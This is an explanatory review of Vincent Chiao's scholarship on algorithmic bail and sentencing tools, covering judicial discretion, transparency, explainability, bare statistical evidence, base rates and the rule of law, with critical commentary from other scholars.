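*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and artificial intelligence, gives details of the study that matter for his argument. The study measured crime mainly by failures to appear, which many people would regard as less serious than a new assault. Judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants, and stricter judges did not focus on detaining the riskiest people.

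A program that predicted the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour also did better than the judges. This is the closest support for Chiao's sentencing proposal, because it suggests that predicting what judges usually do can filter out some of the noise in individual decisions. But researchers cannot check sentences the way they checked the bail decisions, against what defendants went on to do.

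A better prediction also does not help if judges ignore it. Bagaric and Wolf report that in Virginia 59 per cent of defendants whom a risk-assessment tool rated as low risk still went to prison. Some may have committed crimes serious enough for prison regardless of their risk, so the figure does not prove that judges ignored the tool. Zerilli (2022), in *Algorithmic sentencing*, reviews research on how people work with automated tools and finds that the results do not apply straightforwardly to judges, whose incentives, aims and ideologies seem to disrupt the usual pattern.

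Chiao knew about this problem in 2018. He cited researchers who blamed judicial indifference for the failure of earlier Canadian efforts to make sentencing more systematic. He also noted that some advisory guidelines had become irrelevant, while others had nearly as much influence as guidelines that judges must normally follow. He still preferred advice, partly because it would stop prosecutors from controlling the sentence through their choice of charge. The narrowing he expects is plausible but would depend a good deal on local judges.

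Van Wingerden and Plesničar (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, challenge the comparative test. They agree that a modest improvement on current practice is worth having, but argue that nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing the ideal it is meant to approach. Their standard is legitimacy, and they ask whether human or machine judges better achieve it.

This objection is weaker for bail, where the law specifies most of what judges should try to prevent. Even at sentencing, people can recognize some improvements without a complete ideal. For example, most people would agree that two similar cashiers should not receive different sentences because one judge was hungry. But deciding whether 45 days is better than 10 requires a standard. The ideal of equality in Chiao's book might provide one, though he does not seem to have used it to answer this chapter.

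### Whether every case is unique

Defenders of judicial discretion often say that every case is unique and that a program is too crude to do justice to it. A mandatory minimum sentence is a simple algorithm that is crude in this way, but Chiao thinks it is a mistake to generalize from such rules to programs that can consider hundreds or thousands of features. He compares this to arguing that no digital image could represent the *Mona Lisa* because a grid of sixteen pixels cannot. He then distinguishes three things the claim about uniqueness might mean.

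It might mean that courts need not treat like cases alike. Taken literally, this rejects the rule of law, and it would count against judges as well as programs because both apply general rules. On a milder reading, several sentences may be equally acceptable for the same crime. Chiao agrees, but a program can recommend a range, as the US federal guidelines do. If anything from 30 to 60 days would be acceptable for the cashier, five years would still be wrong, and a program could help screen out such mistakes.

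It might instead mean that courts should treat like cases alike, but that no two cases are ever alike. Chiao answers that only some differences are legally relevant. One defendant may be likely to miss court because he has missed it before, and another because he has a ticket to leave the country. If both risks are above the level that justifies detention, it does not matter that their causes differ or that they are not exactly equal. Sentencing requires more comparison between offenders, but even there only a limited amount of detail is relevant.

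The most modest version of the claim is that cases can be alike but programs miss relevant features that a judge would notice. Chiao takes this empirical claim seriously, and he thinks it should be settled by testing particular programs against what judges have done, often quickly and with little information. Bracanovic (2026), in *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, also questions the belief that human judgment is irreplaceable, drawing on Peter Singer's utilitarianism.

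In his 2018 article, Chiao allows for what psychologists call "broken leg" cases, in which an improbable event defeats a normally reliable prediction. One can be fairly sure that a man who goes to the cinema every Friday will go this week, unless he has just broken his leg. A judge has to stay alert for such facts. But too strong a belief that each case is unique makes racial bias impossible to identify, because one can find it only by comparing how courts treat people in similar positions.

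### Regulators, reasons and blame

Defendants cannot argue with an algorithm's score the way they can with a judge. Chiao accepts that they should be able to correct false information, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else, but he does not think traditional due process also gives them a right to challenge the program's design. Canadian bail law does not tell judges how much weight to give a job or a criminal record, and defendants generally cannot appeal merely because one judge weighs these factors differently from another.

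Chiao would have a specialist regulator check the design. Judges and lawyers rarely have the statistical training to do it, and separate court cases are a poor way to keep a technical instrument reliable. This seems sensible for faults that affect thousands of people. It is less reassuring for a defendant whose circumstances the program handles badly even though it works well on average, so the judge's freedom to depart from the program's result matters a lot.

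Chiao's chapter "Transparency at Sentencing", in Ryberg and Roberts's *Sentencing and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the comparative test to the complaint that nobody can see how an algorithm reached its result. It asks whether human judges are any more transparent. Chiao had argued in 2019 that judges can give reasons for a decision, but that the reasons people give in public often differ from what moved them. A judge may sincerely cite the breach of trust when the cashier's manner in court had more influence on the sentence. Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine?* likewise calls the judge's brain a black box.

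Chiao concedes that there is something unsettling about a reliable program whose correlations mean nothing even to experts. His comparison does not remove that worry. A judge's stated reasons are also useful even when they are not the real cause of the sentence, because an appeal court can examine whether they justify it. In *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency* (2022), Ryberg complains that critics often mention opacity but seldom explain exactly what is wrong with it. The 2018 proposal avoids part of the difficulty because the judge must still give her own reasons.

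Communicative theories of punishment raise a different problem, because a machine cannot blame anyone. Chiao replies that bail and policing decisions come before any finding of guilt, so they are not occasions for blame. He adds that a prediction of risk may convey no moral message and still not interfere with one, and that Duff himself allows preventive reasons a place in punishment. At sentencing, a program that predicts proportionate sentences might even make the message clearer by removing arbitrary differences. These replies are most convincing when a judge still pronounces and explains the sentence. They would be less convincing as a defense of Thomsen's automated system, where the offender might reasonably wonder who was blaming her.

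Private companies develop most of these tools, and Chiao himself doubts that their incentives will lead them to serve the poor and marginalized people whom criminal courts mostly deal with. He recommends public development or, more realistically, a public regulator. He considers the present state of American criminal justice deplorable and admits that improving on it is a low bar. Even a program that made bail decisions more accurate or sentences less biased could be a missed opportunity if similar predictions could help officials offer people housing, counselling or treatment before they ended up in court.

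## Disagreement, explanation and statistical evidence, 2021 to 2026

Chiao's 2018 proposal treated disagreement among judges as a fault that a program might reduce. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making When Humans Disagree About Ends* (2021), he and the American legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez argued that disagreement can itself be a reason to use a machine. Their argument reverses the common view that machines may take over tasks with settled aims, but that people should keep tasks on which even experts disagree.

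Suppose the cashier who took $400 could come before any of three judges. The first wants the sentence to match her guilt and would give her 30 days in jail. The second wants to deter other cashiers and would give her 90. The third wants her to change and would order counselling and no jail. A lawyer who appears in that courthouse every week may know what to expect from each judge, but the cashier may go to court only once in her life, and the sentence looks random to her. Brennan-Marquez and Chiao consider this kind of randomness intolerable. A program that combined the three views, for example by averaging them at 40 days, would give her the same sentence whichever judge presided.

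Their argument distinguishes uncertainty from what they call indeterminacy. More evidence can help judges who are unsure whether a defendant will come back to court, but not judges who know every relevant fact and disagree about what the sentence is for.

However, a predictable compromise may serve no defensible aim. The first judge thinks forty days is more than the cashier deserves, the second thinks it is too short to deter anyone, and the third thinks jail would do harm. A judge could defend the figure only by saying that it lies between other people's figures. Brennan-Marquez and Chiao can fairly answer that they claim only a gain in predictability, which must be weighed against the machine's other strengths and weaknesses, but that makes their conclusion modest.

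A legislature could also make sentences predictable by choosing one aim, and those sentences would then have a rationale. Legislatures tend to avoid that choice. Canada's Criminal Code lists six objectives of sentencing and generally leaves judges to weigh them. The gain in predictability also depends on who can use the program. If only the court can run it, the cashier knows no more about her likely sentence than before.

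Other legal scholars would start from the opposite presumption. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that people already rely too eagerly on algorithmic decisions, and that they should better understand the considerations raised by decisions about human beings before delegating any such decisions.

### Who needs to understand the program

Chiao's next joint article, written with Martin Heslop, was about explainability, the degree to which the reasons for a system's output can be explained to people in terms they can use. The University of Toronto Faculty of Law lists it as *Explainability and the Epistemic Division of Labour in Adjudication*, published in the *University of Toronto Law Journal* in 2023. In an epistemic division of labour, people know different things and rely on one another for what they don't know.

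Courts already depend on such arrangements. A judge who accepts a DNA match usually could not have run the test, and the analyst who ran it may know little about the law of evidence. The idea suggests that different people need to understand different things about a program. A statistician should know how its developers trained it and how often it is wrong. The judge should know what the output means and when to distrust it. The defendant should know which facts about her it used, so that she can correct any that are wrong. This fits Chiao's earlier view that a specialist regulator, rather than each defendant, should check a program's design.

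The comparison with DNA holds only partly, because someone understands the whole of a DNA test and can answer questions about it in court. Nobody can explain why some machine-learning systems produce one output rather than another, so trust in those systems ultimately rests on their past performance.

Cox (2026) gives a reason to doubt the argument that human judges should be kept because they can explain their decisions. Judges sometimes do not know what they ought to do. A judge torn between two theories of punishment might choose a sentence that neither theory supports, and would then have trouble using either to explain it. Brennan-Marquez and Chiao's problem can therefore arise within a single judge's reasoning as well as between judges.

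The case for explanation looks stronger when the explanation is meant to let someone object. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) examines the rights to an explanation in European law. The right under the EU's data protection regulation covers only decisions made entirely by machine, which excludes most court tools. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers systems that assist judges. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the data protection right exists mainly to let people contest decisions.

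Some explanations serve that purpose much better than others. The cashier has little to argue with if she learns only that a program is usually accurate, but if she learns that two missed hearings raised her score, she can point out that one of them belongs on somebody else's record. The explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it gives the factors that affected her score and not merely a plausible story. Metikoš and van Domselaar ask whether courts should accept a less accurate system to get such explanations.

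Chiao would let the cashier correct false information, so he has reason to want specific and faithful explanations, at least of the facts used. The larger difference is over the value of objecting. Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss theories on which a hearing respects a person's dignity even if it doesn't change the result. A regulator who checks the program on the cashier's behalf may catch more errors than she could, but cannot give her the respect that a hearing would on these theories.

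Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that explanation matters even to someone who cares only about results. He is responding to writers who think reliability is enough, several of whom write about medicine. His main evidence is that an accurate program does not reliably make its users accurate. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time, while those who could consult a program with 86 per cent accuracy were right 53.9 per cent of the time, because they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements with it. In another experiment, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85 per cent accurate program put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one.

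Neither group consisted of judges, so the size of the effect in court is unknown. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a better program means better sentences. Buijsman would still allow opaque systems, as long as people can explain the final decision without referring to the program's workings, but would avoid uses that reduce people to checking its outputs. A judge using Chiao's sentencing algorithm would meet Buijsman's condition if she worked out her own sentence before consulting the prediction, but might not if she started from the predicted 45 days and looked for reasons to depart from it.

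### The prison yard

Some people would object to the use of a program in court even if it were fair, transparent and easy to understand. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, published in the journal *Episteme* in 2023, Chiao tries to find the best argument for their unease, though he does not share it.

The first of his two starting claims, which he calls the Anodyne Thought, is that we always have reason to value accurate verdicts. Other reasons may outweigh this one, but nothing cancels it. Similarly, a promise to meet a friend still counts for something when an emergency outweighs it, but not when the friend has released you from it. If accuracy always counts in this way, a program that makes verdicts more accurate always has something in its favour.

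The second claim, the Powerful Intuition, is that showing something to be true of many people just like you is very different from showing it to be true of you. Legislatures make general rules, and courts are supposed to apply them to particular people. A program that finds patterns in other people's cases does not seem to do this, however accurate it is.

Legal philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades, often using an invented case. Of one hundred prisoners in a yard, ninety-nine attack a guard and one refuses, but nothing shows which one. Prosecutors charge Jones, who was in the yard. The probability that he took part is 99 per cent, yet most people think a court should not convict him. If a witness said she saw Jones hit the guard, many would convict, even though witnesses are wrong more than 1 per cent of the time. The figure of 99 in 100 is *bare statistical evidence*,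 which gives the rate of something in a group but does not distinguish one member from another.

Chiao first argues that the intuition applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Trusting a witness also depends on a generalization about how well people see and remember. A judge who detains a defendant because he has no job is generalizing about unemployed people, usually without testing the generalization. And some legal questions, such as whether to release someone on bail, are themselves about probabilities.

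Courts also accept statistics about past events when they have little other evidence, as when a DNA database produces the only link to a suspect. Sometimes a court's refusal to accept such statistics troubles people. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man on death row in Georgia offered a study indicating that killers of white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than killers of Black victims. The US Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four because the study did not show that anyone had discriminated in his case.

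### Accuracy over many cases

The philosophers and legal scholars David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offer what Chiao considers probably the most sophisticated account of what is wrong with convicting Jones. They call a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. If Jones had stayed out of the attack, the witness would probably not have said she saw him, but the statistical evidence would still have pointed to him. Similarly, before checking a lottery result, you can be almost certain that you lost, but you would be just as certain if you had won.

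Enoch and his colleagues reject the idea that courts may convict only when they *know* the defendant is guilty, calling it "knowledge fetishism". Their practical objection is that a prisoner who expects to be convicted whether or not he joins the attack has less incentive to stay out of it. Chiao replies that the effect will vary, since many people do not know how courts use evidence, and most refrain from assault for moral and social reasons anyway. Where the effect is large, it may outweigh a gain in accuracy, a possibility the Anodyne Thought allows.

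He then disputes the focus on a single case. Courts could instead ask how well a method of deciding tracks the truth over many cases, a property he calls *diagnosticity*. Doctors assess tests in this way, though they use "sensitivity" differently, to mean the share of people with a condition whom the test detects. *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

Chiao gives the example of a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity, used on 1,000 people. He first sets the *base rate*, the share of people who have the condition, at 10 per cent and then at 30 per cent.

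| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 270 |
| Missed | 10 | 30 |
| People without the condition | 900 | 700 |
| Correctly cleared | 720 | 560 |
| Wrongly flagged | 180 | 140 |
| Flagged people who have the condition | 33.3% | 65.9% |
| Cleared people who do not have it | 98.6% | 94.9% |

The test is equally good in both columns, but a positive result is much less reliable at the lower base rate, where two out of three people flagged do not have the condition. At the higher rate, only about one in three does not. (Chiao prints 0.98 and 0.65 where the exact figures round to 0.99 and 0.66.) A court that looked only at the test's sensitivity and specificity would not know how far to trust a positive result.

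The base rate also depends on which people are counted. Chiao adds 9,900 innocent townspeople to the 100 prisoners and applies the rule "believe someone guilty if he was in the yard". The rule is right about all 99 attackers and all 9,900 townspeople, and wrong about the one innocent prisoner. Its specificity, the share of innocent people it classifies correctly, is zero among the prisoners alone but 9,900 out of 9,901, or about 99.99 per cent, across the town.

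Chiao misstates the town's specificity as 0.99, which would mean about 99 innocent people wrongly accused instead of one. The correct figure favours his argument. He also mislabels 1 minus specificity, the share of innocent people wrongly accused, as the false negative rate. It is the false positive rate, but nothing later in the article depends on the label.

Chiao also makes a slip in describing the court's choice, comparing 99 correct convictions and one false one with 100 false acquittals. Acquitting everybody would produce 99 false acquittals and one correct one, that of the innocent man the dispute is about. Chiao's conclusion still stands, because convicting everybody would give 99 correct verdicts rather than one.

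On the corrected figures, acquitting everyone is the better policy only if one false conviction is worse than 99 false acquittals. Someone who accepts the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer would have to convict. Chiao leaves open how to weigh the two kinds of error, because that depends on the harm each causes.

Enlarging the population helps Chiao's argument less than the jump in specificity suggests. In both versions, the rule produces 100 accusations, 99 of them correct. The innocent prisoner is certain to be convicted in both, and he gains nothing from the acquittal of townspeople nobody suspected. Chiao grants that ruling out people who were never in question does not make a test acceptable. Di Bello and O'Neil's complaint about unequal risks of mistaken conviction applies fully to the innocent prisoner. Long-run accuracy is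 a good reason to take statistical evidence seriously, but it does not answer their complaint, which is about how a system distributes its errors.

### The objection from the rule of law

The philosopher Georgi Gardiner has argued that a court wrongs a defendant if it convicts him by mistake and can say only that some mistakes are to be expected. Chiao finds this mysterious. He says a wrongful conviction is wrong because the defendant is innocent. An innocent man who spent years in prison because of a mistaken witness has suffered no less than one imprisoned on reliable statistics.

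He takes an argument about the rule of law more seriously. The state may punish Jones only if Jones broke the law, and courts exist partly to check this in each case. A court that relies on the figure of 99 in 100 has checked only that the state would usually be entitled to punish someone in Jones's position. Even if the court does Jones no wrong, it may have failed in its duty to prevent arbitrary power.

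Chiao first replies that this shows only that something besides accuracy matters. Accuracy would lose its value only if the other value had something like absolute priority. But if a false conviction were infinitely bad, a court that could make mistakes could never convict anyone. This reply succeeds against the claim that accuracy counts for nothing, but few critics of algorithms need that claim. They can say that accuracy matters but is often outweighed.

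His second reply is that the rule of law also requires courts to treat like cases alike, which they cannot do without generalizing. He discusses Shonubi, who was sentenced for smuggling heroin through JFK airport in New York. The trial court estimated how much he had carried from the amounts found on other Nigerian couriers at the same airport. It could have compared him with left-handed couriers or with those who had his day job, but any comparison selects some features and ignores others. Chiao sees the same process in ordinary sentencing, where lawyers argue about which earlier cases the present one resembles.

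But the two kinds of comparison seem different. A judge who compares the cashier with earlier thieves already knows what the cashier took and is asking how the law treats such thefts. The court in Shonubi's case used other people's conduct to decide what he had done. As Jorgensen (2021) recounts in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Judge Newman rejected the estimate on appeal because the evidence had to point specifically to behaviour for which the defendant was responsible. The principle of treating like cases alike therefore supports Chiao's sentencing algorithm better than it supports convicting Jones.

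Finally, Chiao thinks the objection overrates courts. Some legal traditions rely more on legislatures to restrain officials. Litigation is slow and expensive, and many people cannot afford a lawyer. If speed cameras became reliable enough, he suggests, their accuracy could protect drivers from arbitrary tickets better than a judge who questions a police officer. This is plausible for speeding, but a speed camera measures the particular car. If the driver had gone more slowly, the reading would have been lower. Because the camera's evidence is sensitive in Enoch's sense, the example supports automation but not reliance on bare statistics.

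### Fairness to the person predicted

Jorgensen's article came out before Chiao's and starts from the right to be "treated as an individual". Jorgensen interprets this as a right to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. It therefore allows a court to use a statistical prediction, but only if people can know which facts will count and can deliberately avoid them. Burdens that people cannot avoid must be fairly distributed or bring larger benefits to the same people.

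A defendant can usually avoid missing a hearing, but he has no control over his age or whether he grew up poor. Jorgensen concludes that the right rules out the most common uses of algorithms in bail decisions and street crime, though it may permit them against white-collar crime. This position is compatible with the Anodyne Thought, because Jorgensen can agree that accuracy always counts and still ask who has to bear the burden of achieving it. Chiao's earlier concern with ex ante fairness gives him reason to ask the same question, but his arguments in *Episteme* do not settle it.

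Another argument concerns blame. The philosopher Lara Buchak imagines that someone has stolen your phone and only Jake and Barbara were in the room. Even if men steal phones ten times as often as women, you should not blame Jake, because blaming him requires believing that he did it, and the statistic is only about men in general. Some philosophers think the same holds for decisions about who deserves a loan or which child a social worker should visit. For example, an agency might screen out a call about a girl because only three in ten children with similar records are mistreated.

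The argument is persuasive for punishment, which expresses blame, but harder to accept for child protection, where visiting one family may mean not visiting another. If a program would find more mistreated children than the staff would on their own, refusing to use it also harms the children who are missed as a result.

### Work since 2023

Chiao has also written with Alon Harel about online content moderation (2023) and disobedience (2024). He discussed artificial intelligence in "Be not afraid of AI in the courtroom", an undated episode of the *Meet the Expert Podcast* from JUST-AI, a centre at the University of Liège. According to the hosts' summary, he predicts that more robust AI systems could help courts reach fairer verdicts. The hosts leave open how courts should then interpret litigants' due process rights.

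"The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene" is more radical. It appeared on 31 October 2025 in Olsen, Slosser and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Humans and the Law* (2025), where Routledge lists it as the last of fifteen chapters, though Chiao's faculty profile still calls it forthcoming. The University of Oxford outlines the argument in *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), its announcement of his lecture of the same title. On this view, governing people by general rules is valuable because they can remember and process only so much, favour their friends, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Advanced AI systems do not share these limits and may help people overcome them without general rules. The rule of law is a "social technology" whose value may fall as other technologies take over its functions.

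In *Episteme* Chiao had argued that the rule of law might survive with less reliance on courts. Here he suggests that people might eventually have less need of the rule of law itself. But the people subject to an AI system's decisions would still have ordinary human limits. A system that judged every case on all its facts might be very accurate and still leave the cashier unable to tell in advance what would get her punished. That is close to the unpredictability that he and Brennan-Marquez had called intolerable. She could perhaps ask the system before she acted, but she would then depend on whoever controlled it. General rules also help to restrain the people in control.
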